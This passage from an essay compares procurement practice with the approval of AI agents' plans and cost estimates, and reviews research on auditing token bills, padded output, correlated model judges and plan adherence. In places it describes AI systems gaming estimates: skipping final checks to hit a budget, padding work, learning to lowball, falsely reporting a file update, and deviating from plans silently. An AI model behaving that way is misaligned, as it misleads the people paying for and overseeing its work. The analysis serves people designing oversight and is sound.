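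These rules mainly guard against overpricing. If a contractor bids 70 for work that its own data show will cost 100, there is no inflated price to cut. The rules affect a lowballer later, when it tries to recover the missing 30. For example, a contractor that asks 50 for a large change while holding a subcontractor's quote of 20 would have to disclose the quote, which limits what it can recover.

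The statute covers facts, including the facts behind a judgment, but not the judgment itself. That distinction would suit AI proposers. An estimate of eighteen worker runs is a judgment, so nobody can certify that it is right. But a log showing that the last forty similar jobs averaged thirty runs is a fact, and a customer could require the provider to certify that it has disclosed its records of similar jobs. A provider that withheld the log would breach the contract, and the customer would not have to prove what the system expected when it wrote the plan.

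### Sharing the overrun

Under a cost-sharing contract, the buyer and the contractor agree on a target cost and split any difference between it and the verified cost. With a target of 100, an actual cost of 130 and equal sharing, the contractor bears 15 of the overrun and the buyer pays 115. The contractor would bear all 30 under a fixed price of 100 and none under plain metering.

Splitting the difference between target and actual cost equally deters low quotes but rewards high ones. A contractor that gets a target of 130 for a job costing 100 keeps 15 of the difference, unless a rival undercuts it. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out a better arrangement for a buyer who sees the final cost but can't tell how much came from inefficiency and how much from lack of effort. The buyer does best to offer a menu of contracts in which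 a firm that announces a lower cost bears a larger share of any overrun.

Two contracts can show the idea, leaving effort aside. Contract A has a target of 70 and a profit of 20, and the firm bears 75 percent of any overrun or keeps 75 percent of any saving. Contract B has a target of 100, a profit of 5 and a share of 25 percent. One firm knows the job will cost it 70. Another expects a cost of 100, because the job is equally likely to cost it 60 or 140.

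| Firm | Average profit under A (target 70) | Average profit under B (target 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Expects 70 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Expects 100, can cover any loss | −2.5 | 5 |
| Expects 100, has no assets | 13.75 | 7.5 |

The first two firms do best by choosing the contract that matches their expectations. The third lowballs, because it keeps the gain of 27.5 if the job costs 60 and defaults instead of bearing the loss of 32.5 if it costs 140. With these numbers, any firm with assets below 17.5 would also lowball. Cost sharing therefore works only if the buyer can see the cost and the bidder can pay its share.

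An AI proposer often meets the first condition but fails the second, and a small developer may too. A large provider could pay, and would not need to pay much. In the earlier metered example, the provider gained 2 by winning approval with a low quote. If the overrun is 30, bearing 7 percent of it would cost the provider 2.1 and make the low quote unprofitable.

### What a finished job leaves on record

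An approver with a detailed record of an agent's work can often see where an overrun came from. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's programming runs into five phases, from setup to final checks, and priced each round in four categories of token. The largest expense in every phase was cached input, the text that the model reread at a discount. Sudden jumps in cost came from particular actions, such as opening new files or running tests. Across the models, the more expensive runs on a problem involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

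Judging what the job should have cost is harder. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, and the gap remained on problems that every model solved. An accurate bill can therefore still reflect a wasteful agent. Laffont and Tirole's buyer faces this difficulty, and a menu of contracts or a rival's estimate would help more than a closer audit.

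An approver can measure elapsed time, the fees of outside tools and whether the finished software passes its tests. Other costs are harder to measure. Few customers record how long their staff spend reviewing an agent's work. Repairs may come months later, after other people have changed the same code, and harm may fall on somebody who never contacts the customer. A risk that never led to harm usually leaves nothing to measure. If a plan had a 10 percent chance of wiping a database, about nine runs in ten would look like runs of a safe plan.

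Tying payment only to measured costs can shift spending to unmeasured ones. Suppose a provider must absorb any token costs above $20, and a job is heading for $26. The provider's agent could save the $6 by skipping the last round of checks, and the customer's reviewer might then spend an hour finding the mistakes. The bill would match the estimate, but the job would cost the customer more once the reviewer's time is counted.

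### Who counts the tokens

Cost sharing also lets a dishonest provider profit by overreporting usage. If a job uses 100 but the provider reports 130 against a target of 100, and overruns are split evenly, the customer pays 115 and the provider collects 15 for work that nobody did. Procurement law addresses this by letting the government examine a contractor's records, but a customer of an AI provider usually has only the provider's report.

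The arithmetic of a bill is the easiest part to check. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared charges with published prices at ten gateways, companies that resell access to other firms' models. For GPT-4o, eight charged the expected amount, and the other two charged 7.6 and 62.8 percent too much. The comparison used the token counts that the gateways reported, so it would not have caught a false count.

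An outside auditor can also check the token count for text the customer can see. The same sentence can be divided into tokens in several ways, so a provider could report a division with more tokens than the model produced. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test that estimates how many tokens the model would typically use for each answer and accumulates evidence as the answers come in. In the paper's experiments, the test detected misreporting within about 70 answers and kept the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider below 5 percent. The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can get these for a model with published weights, but for a private model the provider or a regulator would have to grant access.

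Reasoning models write a long working text before they answer, and *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that providers charge for all of it but show customers at most a summary. One sample request in that paper used 2,624 reasoning tokens. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), a provider can inflate such a bill either by reporting tokens that never existed or by adding worthless text to the reasoning. An auditor who can't read the reasoning would have to judge whether its length is plausible and whether it contributed to the answer.

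*CoIn* (2025) proposes that the provider commit to coded fingerprints of the hidden text, which a trusted third party checks for quantity and relevance to the answer. It reports detecting inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a provider could heavily overcharge and still pass this audit and two others, because the audits relied largely on evidence from the provider itself.

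Stronger checks need evidence that the provider can't freely invent. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system in which the customer signs a policy that limits spending, retries and permitted models. Each company that handles a request then signs a record of passing it on. An auditor matches these records one to one with the items on the bill, which exposes a reseller that charges twice for one call. To prove the token count, the provider either runs the model inside protected hardware that can attest to what it computed or supplies a cryptographic proof.

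With signed receipts alone, TokenProv kept 94 to 107 percent of normal throughput in tests on five models, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 forged requests in a simulated attack. It appears practical for providers that want to prove their honesty, but a customer can't impose it on a provider that refuses.

An accurate count can still include padding. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for detecting services that covertly make a model write more than it otherwise would. The audit sends each of 20 questions twice, once as written and once with an extra instruction that normally lengthens the answer. If the service is already lengthening its answers, the extra instruction adds little. In tests on four open models, the false alarm rate averaged under 2 percent.

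They then tried it on 15 third-party services offering GPT models and found signs of padding at seven. They caution that this does not establish deliberate manipulation, because they could not see how the services were configured. All seven advertised models newer than GPT-4o mini, and the four services that advertised GPT-4o mini passed. Some newer models may respond differently to the extra instruction, although a few services advertising the same models as the seven passed.

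Much of this auditing is unnecessary for judging an estimate, because the customer can compare the quote with the invoice however the tokens were counted. The audits matter when the provider's payment or penalty depends on the count, though a ceiling on payment removes some of the need for them. Under the refund contract described earlier, the provider earns nothing for tokens reported beyond one and a half times the estimate, whether or not they are real.

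### Scoring an estimate

An approver or developer that trusts the bill can use it to score the estimate. A scoring rule assigns a number to an estimate based on the outcome, and a good rule gives the best expected score to an estimator that reports its true expectation. Squared error does this for average cost. If a job will cost 60 or 140 with equal chance, an estimate of 100 is off by 40 either way, so its expected squared error is 1,600. An estimate of 70 is off by 10 or 70, so its expected squared error is (100 + 4,900) / 2, or 2,500. Any estimate x for this job has an expected squared error of 1,600 + (x − 100)², which is lowest when x is the true expected cost of 100.

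Scoring an estimate by the absolute size of its error rewards underestimates when a few jobs cost far more than the rest, as Bai and colleagues found with tokens. Suppose a job costs 60 four times in five and 140 the fifth time, for an average of 76. An estimate of 60 is off by 16 on average, while an estimate of 76 is off by 25.6. A developer who trained the system on this rule would teach it to quote 60.

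Squared error also penalises a job that comes in below its estimate, so a provider that quoted 100 for a job that needs only 80 would improve its score, and earn more, by using up the other 20. The kind of padding that Chen and colleagues looked for would make the estimate look accurate.

A reward for winning can also outweigh a squared-error penalty, just as it outweighed the smaller overrun penalty in the earlier training example. A heavy penalty creates a different problem, because only winning plans produce a bill to score. Suppose winning adds 5 to the training reward and the developer subtracts 0.004 times the squared error. An honest estimate of 100 would then lose 6.4 on average to the penalty, leaving the proposer 1.4 worse off on average whenever it won. It would do best to quote a price that nobody accepts, which avoids the penalty.

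### Learning from plans that lost

The record is also distorted because losing plans are never carried out, so their actual costs are unknown. Suppose two proposers compete for jobs that cost 100, and the lower quote wins. One is accurate on average and the other quotes 20 too low on average, and both have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The accurate proposer wins only about 8 percent of the time, mostly when it has made an unusually low guess. Its winning quotes average about 87, and the other's average about 79. An approver who looked only at completed jobs would conclude that the accurate proposer underestimates by 13 and the other by 21, a difference of 8 when the true difference is 20.

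Where work is cheap and reversible, the approver could also run some of the losing plans. In programming, an agent can carry out a losing plan on a separate copy of the code, and the approver can keep only the bill and the test results. Running one losing plan on every tenth job would add roughly 10 percent to spending. The approver should pick these plans at random after all the quotes are in, so that no proposer knows which of its quotes will be checked.

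Each losing plan then has a one-in-forty chance of running. If the developer counts the squared error of each sampled loser forty times, a proposer expects the same penalty for a given quote whether it wins or loses, so it can no longer avoid the penalty by quoting too high to win. The weighting makes the score noisy because one unlucky trial run counts as much as forty ordinary jobs. This method therefore probably suits a provider with thousands of jobs better than a customer with a few dozen.

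Benchmarks already run several models on the same tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan had results for six models on the same 50 programming tasks. The best single model solved 37, but at least one model solved each of 42, so an approver that always picked the right model for each task could have gained five tasks over using that model alone. This gain can't be calculated from the winning models' results alone.

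Trial runs don't work for plans that send emails to customers, trade with real money or pour concrete. They also measure only what the original run would have measured, so a losing plan could look cheaper even if it would have needed more repairs a year later.

### Scoring stated risks

Risk estimates need a scoring rule for probabilities, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated chance of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A proposer that states an 80 percent chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a proposer gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

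When risks are small, the score rewards honesty only slightly. If a plan has a 10 percent chance of failure, a proposer that says so scores 0.0900 on average, where lower is better, and one that says 5 percent scores 0.0925. It would take nearly 600 similar jobs for the honest proposer's lead to reach twice its standard error. A slightly better chance of winning approval could outweigh the worse score from understating the risk. The score also gives no extra weight to failures that do serious harm.

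The past records that Fradkin and Krishnan gave their models improved token forecasts only modestly, but improved stated risks more. Each record was a short card summarising the model's other tasks, usually 92 of them. It gave the model's pass rate, its average stated chance of success and how far its token forecasts had fallen short, with a separate line for tasks from the same software project if there were enough of them. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that the model had passed 81.5 percent of the other tasks after predicting 76.6 percent, and that it typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it forecast.

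With the cards, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.1835 to 0.1693. Their average predicted chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual success rate of 79.0 percent. But a forecaster that predicted 79 percent for every task would have scored about 0.166, slightly better than the models did with their cards. The cards corrected the models' overall confidence, but the models were still poor at predicting which tasks they would fail.

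That may be why the simulated auction results hardly changed. Mean realised profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, and the shortfall against a bidder with perfect knowledge of its own abilities narrowed only from $0.24 to $0.23. These are the bidders' profits, so they give little direct evidence of what a buyer would save.

In the separate market for 50 tasks, a related instruction had the models start from their past pass rate, adjusted for overconfidence, and go higher only if the task looked easier than average. That market solved 28 tasks, a result between those of the two earlier runs without the instruction, so it shows no clear gain. The test also did not train the models on the results, and a proposer that had learned to win with low quotes might have no reason to use the card.

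## Checks before approval that need no threat against the bidder

Procurement has several checks that an approver who doubts a proposer's figures can use to look for better ones before agreeing to the plan. They work even if the bidder does not fear a lawsuit, has no money to lose and does not want another job, and most of them work on honest errors as well as lowballs. But they require the buyer to have good information, and a buyer of AI services will often get that information from another AI model.

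### An estimate from somebody else

In an independent cost estimate, the buyer or an adviser works out what a job should cost without relying on the bidders. US agencies generally prepare one before they award a large construction contract, and they keep it confidential so that bidders can't raise their prices to match it. If the estimate is 100 and a bid is 70, the agency has a reason to question the bid. But the estimator usually knows less about the job than the bidders do, and an agency that badly wants a project can be as optimistic about its cost as any contractor.

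Bai and colleagues see a similar information gap with AI agents. An agent that will do the work can base its forecast on the files it would open and the tools it would use, while a separate estimator has to reconstruct all of that. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests a separate forecaster, a statistical model rather than a language model, trained on records of finished runs. On programming problems with GPT-5.4 as the agent, its forecasts before the work began were off by 144,000 tokens on average, against 152,000 for GPT-5.4's own. Across four sets of tasks and six agent models, its average error at that stage was 2.2 percent worse than that of the best rival method in each case. An outside estimator seems to forecast about as well as the agent itself.

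The separate forecaster estimated uncertainty much better than the agents did. Before the work began, its 90 percent ranges contained the actual total 82 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the agents' own ranges, which were less than half as wide. An approver who reads "70, and almost certainly under 90" in a plan should probably not put much trust in the upper limit of 90.

Such a forecaster needs records of similar work. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their forecaster on a type of task missing from its training data, its error partway through the job was 1.47 times that of the agents' own forecasts. After it had learned from 20 tasks of the new type, the ratio fell to 0.85. A customer with a new kind of job may therefore get a better forecast by asking the agent.

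### Low bids that need an explanation

*Procurement Under Default Risk* (2009) describes European rules under which an abnormally low bid could win only after the buyer had audited the bidder's reliability. Some countries instead used the automatic exclusion described earlier. The European Commission opposed this as bad for competition, and by 2009 buyers in the EU could do it only for small contracts. The directive that replaced these rules in 2014 requires the buyer to ask the bidder to explain its price, and lets the buyer reject the bid if the explanation doesn't account for the low price.

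Automatic exclusion of low bids can cost a buyer much more than it saves. Suppose a buyer receives bids of 70, 98, 100 and 102 and excludes any bid more than 20 percent below the average. The average is 92.5, so the bid of 70 drops out and the buyer pays 98. If the low bidder was going to recover the missing 30 later, for a total of 100, the rule has saved the buyer 2. If the low bidder had a cheaper method, the rule has cost the buyer 28. Leaving aside the other trouble a lowballer causes, excluding the bid makes sense only if the buyer is at least about 93 percent sure that it is a lowball.

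Bidders also adapt to such a rule. In 2008 the Sicilian town of Palma di Montechiaro auctioned a contract to build a police station, with a base price of about €2.3 million. The rule discarded the largest 10 percent of discounts and the smallest 40 percent, then chose the bid closest to the average of the rest. Of 82 valid bids, 24 offered a discount of exactly 7.3151 percent, and a lottery picked the winner from among them. *Procurement Under Default Risk* shows that firms can arrive at identical bids under such a rule without colluding.

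In the paper's model, if an unfinished job would hurt the buyer badly, the buyer does best to pay enough to guarantee completion, choose the winner by lottery and recover the extra money through entry fees. But the firms in the model differ only in what they would lose by defaulting, and none learns its costs until it has won, so a low price doesn't indicate an efficient firm.

AI proposers differ in price. The four Qwen3 models that Alazraki and colleagues tested ranged from $0.05 to $0.36 per million tokens. The cheapest model succeeded 92 percent as often as the most expensive one on the easiest coding tasks, but only 17 percent as often on the hardest. Their auction was built to find cheap bidders, but it still sent too much work to the largest model, since the smallest could have handled 61 percent of the search tasks that went to the largest. A rule against unusually low bids would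 make this worse, because it would tend to exclude the small model from easy tasks as well as hard ones.

Asking for an explanation is better, but a language model can easily write a plausible justification for any figure. The approver should therefore ask for assumptions that somebody can check, such as how many worker runs and failed validations the estimate allows for. In the Factory example, the proposer would have to state that its eighteen runs allow for no failures, and the approver could ask for a second figure that allows for one failure per milestone.

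### Forecasting from similar jobs

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, developed reference class forecasting from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster looks at how far the costs of similar finished projects exceeded their estimates, instead of only adding up the parts of the new project, and raises the new estimate accordingly. This increase is called an uplift. Guidance that Flyvbjerg helped to write for the British Department for Transport in 2004 recommended adding 40 percent to a rail project's estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

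The right uplift depends on what the figure is for. Suppose ten similar jobs cost 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1 and 3.3 times their estimates. The average is 1.5, so an approver budgeting for many such jobs together should count a quote of 70 as 105. An approver with one job who wants about an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should multiply by 1.7 and set aside 119.

In procurement, the weak point is the choice of reference class, because promoters like to argue that their project is unlike the ones that overran. The extra money is also hard to protect, since a contractor who knows that the buyer has 119 available has less reason to stop at 70. An approver of AI work can protect it more easily, by giving the executor a spending limit of 70 and keeping the rest in a reserve that the executor can't see.

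Choosing among several proposers is a harder problem for an approver. Suppose three of them quote for the same kind of job, and the approver always picks the lowest quote.

| Proposer | Quote | Usual bill | Quote with one uplift (× 2) | Quote with the proposer's own uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 | 120 | 120 (× 2) |
| B | 80 | 100 | 160 | 100 (× 1.25) |
| C | 100 | 110 | 200 | 110 (× 1.1) |

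Proposer A wins every time, so the record contains only A's jobs, and their bills come to twice the quotes. Doubling every quote then gives the right budget, because the approver sets aside 120 and spends 120. But the ranking stays the same, so the approver keeps choosing A and spends 20 more on each job than it would with B. With a separate uplift for each proposer, the approver chooses B and still has the right budget. To learn the uplifts for B and C, the approver would need to run some of their losing plans or find results for them elsewhere.

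Real proposers can differ far more than these three. The models Fradkin and Krishnan tested would have needed uplifts of 1.5 to 31 on their token forecasts.

Separate uplifts work until the proposers adapt. If A lowers its quote to 45, the doubled quote is 90, which beats B's 100, and A's bill is still 120. The approver can raise A's uplift to 2.67 after seeing the new bills, but A can then win by quoting 35, which adjusts to about 93. Keeping the uplift secret doesn't help much, because a developer who trains on winning plans will push quotes down without knowing it. However, a proposer can adapt only if something changes its behavior, such as new training, a new prompt or a memory of past auctions.

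### Paying for a trial stage

A buyer who can't judge an estimate can pay for the first part of the work and decide on the rest afterwards. In the Factory example, the plan allows six runs for each of three milestones. If the first milestone takes ten because validation failed and two features needed fixing, the approver can expect about thirty runs instead of eighteen. The approver learns this after about a third of the runs and can still stop.

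An agent's early rounds also use few tokens. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about 40 percent of its rounds setting up and exploring the code before it began a fix. In the earlier example of a thirty-round run, the first twelve rounds use only about a sixth of the tokens. By contrast, an agent's forecast of its own costs can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost about a third as much as the task itself, and Claude Sonnet 4's cost more than twice as much as the task. Unlike a forecast, a trial stage also leaves some finished work.

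Forecasts also improve once the work has started. The forecaster that Ouyang and colleagues built was no better than the best rival method at the start of a job, but partway through, its errors were 28 percent smaller on average. Its average error on programming problems with GPT-5.4 fell from 144,000 tokens to 80,000. Some of that drop is automatic, because less of the job remains to forecast.

Contractors can game a trial by assigning their best people to it and replacing them later, and a provider could likewise use a stronger model for the trial than for the rest of the work. The approver can guard against this by requiring the same model version throughout. A plan can also put the easy features first, so someone other than the proposer should choose which part to try. A trial that includes only exploration won't show how often validation fails.

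Buyers also worry that the firm that did the first stage will be expensive to replace. This matters less in programming if another agent can pick up the code, although it would have to read the code first. Trials with several competing proposers use extra runs. If three proposers each use ten runs on the first milestone and the winner then needs another twenty, the job takes fifty runs instead of thirty. The extra runs are worthwhile only when the proposers are likely to differ a great deal.

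### When the planner does not do the work

US federal rules have long barred a contractor that writes the complete specification for a product from supplying it, at least for the first production contract. Otherwise the contractor could write the requirements around its own product, or leave gaps and charge for filling them later. The rule can exclude the firm that knows the product best, although it exempts firms that did the development work. A contractor that won't have to build the product also has less reason to check that it can be built.

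For an AI plan, the equivalent rule would have different parties plan and execute the work. The planner's side would then earn nothing from extra tokens if the work grew. A planner paid only for accepted plans would still gain from a low estimate, so its fee should be the same whether or not the approver accepts the plan.

The planner then has little reason to make the plan workable. Suppose it estimates 70 because it forgot to include moving the old data to the new system, and the job costs 100. The planner loses nothing, and if the executor blames the plan, the planner can reply that the executor was wasteful. The approver could ask the executor to price the plan too, and a quote of 95 would reveal the gap before approval. But an executor that charges by the token also benefits if the plan goes ahead, so it may agree with 70. It has a stronger reason to look for omissions if it has to pay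 part of any overrun, though it may then quote too much.

One model can be both planner and executor. *Role Architectures* explains that in Drexler's open agency model, this may take only different prompts. The provider is then paid for both roles, so it still gains from a low quote. Using two models from the same provider doesn't remove this incentive, but using models from two companies does, unless the executor's company pays the planner's for referrals.

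When the planner and executor share a model, the planner is likely to propose steps that the executor can carry out. But a model that leaves failed validation out of a plan will probably leave it out of the price too. Hiring a second company solves this problem only if its model makes different mistakes.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Evidence suggests that different companies' models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was no better than its best single member, and on two further sets of questions it was 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points worse.

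Kohli's title comes from a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give as much information as n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Kohli's panel included some fairly old models, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right at least 91 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. The errors of frontier models were nearly uncorrelated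 with those of small open models (0.07).

Adding a weaker model of a different kind to a panel may make its judgments more independent, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On one set of questions, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another set, the larger panel was the most accurate one tested.

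Neither study tested cost estimates, where the problem may be worse. Suppose three models estimate a job that will cost 100, and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the average of the three estimates has a standard deviation of 5.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, it is 8.4. If all three models also tend to estimate 20 too low, the average will centre on 80 however many models with the same tendency the approver adds. A shared tendency to underestimate is quite likely, since all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested had it. Correcting it takes records of past bills.

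An auction built by Alazraki and colleagues, in which four models score one another's plans and their own, gives approvers a reason to be cautious about ignoring how a proposer's own model rates its plan. Removing each bidder's vote on its own plan lowered the success rate from 67.3 to 64.1 percent on search tasks and from 61.1 to 58.8 percent on coding. Keeping only the bidders' own votes was much worse for coding, at 48.7 percent, and sent more work to the small models, which seem to rate their own plans more confidently.

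Part of the loss may come from having one fewer vote, because removing any one of the four judges also lowered success, by as much as 2.9 points on coding. All four were Qwen3 models, so the other three votes may have been less independent than they seem. The judges voted on the quality of plans, not their cost, and the experiment didn't train any model to win. A model that had learned to win might always give its own plans top marks. Still, the result is evidence against simply banning self-assessment. An approver could keep the proposer's estimate as one opinion among several, and give it less weight if it stops predicting actual costs.

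## Plan revision after approval, compared with change orders

Even a careful approver may learn halfway through the work that a plan will cost more. In construction, a lowballer makes up its shortfall at this stage through change orders. The counterpart for AI agents is a plan revision, an open request to alter a plan after approval. An agent can also depart from the plan without asking, and this silent deviation gives the approver no chance to refuse the change.

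### Why contracts change after award

A change order is weak evidence that the contractor bid low on purpose. Engineers estimate how much asphalt a highway needs before anyone has dug up the old surface, and their drawings contain mistakes. Boston's "Big Dig" highway project had 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts, which led to $1.6 billion in overruns, according to the 2007 draft of the highway study by Bajari and colleagues. In Vermont, more than 80 percent of highway and bridge projects between 2004 and 2009 had change orders, which raised their cost by 8 percent on average.

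Once a contractor is on site, a replacement would have to inspect somebody else's half-finished work and take responsibility for it. Bidders know this when they set their prices.

California's highway department, whose contracts the study covers, lists the items a job needs and estimates the quantity of each. Contractors bid a price per unit, the lowest estimated total wins, and the department pays for the quantities actually used. In the draft's example, a contractor bids $25 a ton for 25,000 tons of asphalt and $9 a square yard for 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. If it expects the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk, it can bid $26.60 and $5 instead. Its total bid is the same, so it is just as likely to win, but it can expect $20,000 more in payment. The department can reject a badly unbalanced bid, and it renegotiates when a quantity differs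 from the estimate by 25 percent or more.

A proposer can't use this trick if its AI plan uses one model at one published token price. If the plan mixes cheap and expensive models, the proposer could use the expensive ones for the steps it expects to grow.

Changes also cost the contractor money. In theory, a contractor that expects a dollar of profit from later changes should lower its bid by a dollar. But for certain kinds of change, the draft found that bids rose by about two dollars for each dollar of later payment, which implies that the changes cost contractors more than they brought in. Renegotiation takes time, and a new instruction interrupts the crew's work. In their published study, Bajari and colleagues found that these adaptation costs were far larger than the markups bidders earn from private information and market power. Because bidders charge for the changes they expect, buyers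 presumably pay these costs even on jobs that end up changing little.

An AI agent has no idle crew, so its adaptation costs are probably smaller than a contractor's. The largest part may be the approver's time. If an approver earns $60 an hour, ten minutes spent on a revision request costs $10, which can be more than the cost of the extra tokens.

### Overruns that suit the buyer

A final price above the award price can be good for the buyer. Herweg and Schwarz (2017), in *Optimal Cost Overruns*, model a buyer that can order a standard or a fancy design, such as a two-lane or a three-lane bridge, and cannot commit to never renegotiating. Suppliers' costs differ more for the fancy design than for the standard one. Under these conditions, the buyer does best to auction the standard design, even if it expects to want the fancy one later.

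Suppose a third lane would add 40 to the bridge's value, and two suppliers have these costs:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with two lanes | 50 | 60 |
| Cost with three lanes | 70 | 95 |
| Gain from adding the third lane | 20 | 5 |

Each supplier expects to split that gain equally with the buyer, so A would accept as little as 40 for the two-lane bridge and B as little as 57.50. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, A gets the job at 57.50. It then adds the third lane for 30, which covers its extra cost of 20 and its half of the gain. The buyer pays 87.50 for three lanes. If it had asked for three lanes at the start, A would have won at B's cost of 95. The buyer therefore saves 7.50, despite an overrun of 52 percent of the award price.

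The saving depends on the buyer's strength in the renegotiation. If A could take the whole gain, A would bid 30 and B would bid 55, the third lane would cost 40, and the buyer would pay 95 either way. Herweg and Schwarz also find that the fancy design becomes the better starting point as renegotiation becomes more likely to break down. They acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of buyers choosing simple designs to get this saving, although there is evidence that bidders bid lower when they expect to gain from later changes.

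An approver of AI plans could do something similar by having proposers compete on a minimal version of a program and adding features afterwards. The final total would then exceed the first estimate, even if that estimate was accurate for the minimal version. An approver who keeps records should therefore separate revisions that add something new from revisions that raise the estimate for work already in the plan, since only the latter show that the proposer underestimated.

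Price competition can discourage proposers from pointing out mistakes in the approver's request. Suppose the request leaves out moving the old data to a new system. A proposer that points this out and quotes 100 may lose to one that quotes 70 without mentioning it. Herweg and Schmidt, in *Auctions vs Negotiations*, show that negotiating with one seller brings out such information early and an auction does not. Negotiation does better when sellers are likely to know more about possible design improvements, when renegotiation is costly and when the buyer bargains from a strong position. A coding agent that asks clarifying questions before it plans also brings out some of this information early. An approver could also ask every proposer what the request leaves out, correct the request and then ask for prices.

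### Continuing or switching

Suppose an approver chooses a plan quoted at 70 over a rival's plan at 100. After the agent has spent 60, it asks for 70 more. The total would be 130, so the approver would have done better to choose the rival. But the 60 is already spent, so only the further cost matters now.

| Choice after 60 has gone | Further cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the first agent | 70 | 130 |
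| Rival starts again | 100 | 160 |
| Rival reuses the work | 50 | 110 |

If the rival has to start again, the approver should agree to the request. If the rival can build on the existing work and finish for 50, switching saves 20. The approver can also stop, which is best if finishing would add less than 50 to the value of the existing work.

The same comparison limits hold-up. Suppose the first agent could finish for 40, but its provider charges fixed prices and can ask for whatever it likes. If a rival would have to start again for 100, the provider can ask for almost 100, or 60 more than the work requires. If a rival can finish for 50, the provider can ask for only about 10 more than the work requires. The overcharge is limited to the switching cost, which is the difference between what a newcomer and the incumbent would need to finish.

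Software has low switching costs when the work sits in shared files with a change history, a log and tests that a new agent can run. The new agent may use fewer tokens, because it starts without the first agent's long conversation. The forecaster that Ouyang and colleagues built has a term for this effect. If one stretch of work adds g tokens to the conversation and the next makes n calls to the model, the second stretch uses n × g extra tokens, because each call rereads those g tokens.

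In the earlier example, each round adds 5,000 tokens, so twenty rounds leave 100,000 tokens of history. Ten more rounds with the same agent use 1.275 million input tokens, of which a million is rereading that history. A new agent that knew what to do could finish in ten rounds with 275,000 tokens. If it first needed twelve rounds to explore the code, it would use 1.265 million, about the same as the first agent. The first agent's disadvantage shrinks if it condenses its history as it goes. An approver can also get much of the benefit of switching without changing providers, by restarting the same model with a summary.

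Switching to another agent is harder when the first one has done things that nobody can undo, such as emailing customers or moving half of a database. It is also harder when important information exists only in the first agent's conversation, such as why it rejected an obvious design or which server it left running. Inaccurate reports make this worse. In a study of complaints about agents, one user learned that one of fifteen files lacked an update the agent had claimed to make. A replacement agent that relied on that report would build on the same mistake.

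An approver can reduce the later cost of switching to a rival by requiring, for example, working code and a short handover note at every milestone. If each note costs 2 and the job has three milestones, that adds 6 to the bill, which is worthwhile if it reduces the rival's cost to finish from 100 to 50.

### Who gains when the plan grows

A contractor that wins a change order keeps whatever the buyer pays above cost, but a provider that bills by the token can't set its own price for a change. If its margin is 30 percent, an extra 70 in usage charges earns it 21, whether or not the extra work was necessary. It gains from every revision the approver accepts, even if somebody else wrote the plan. It loses the rest of the job if the approver switches to another company, but still earns its margin on the remaining work if the approver switches to another of its models.

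The model receives none of the money from a plan revision, so a revision request alone is not evidence of an attempt to raise the bill. Training could still make such requests common. If a developer rewards finished tasks and ignores their cost, its models will tend to keep working, and a provider that sells usage has little reason to correct this. The provider also writes the software that determines when an agent must stop and ask.

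Approving a plan can also mean approving later additions to it. Factory's orchestrator can add fixes during the work, so a user who approves a plan of eighteen runs has arguably approved some of the extra runs too. EU procurement law allows later changes that the original contract provided for in clear, precise and unequivocal terms. An equivalent clause in an AI plan might allow up to two fixes per milestone and require the AI to ask before adding a third.

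### Departures that nobody requests

An approver can control a revision only if the request reaches them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied how closely coding agents follow a plan, using 21,120 runs of four models on real bug reports. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it and validate the fix. This plan was text in the agent's instructions, and nothing enforced it. The model chose each action mainly based on what had just happened.

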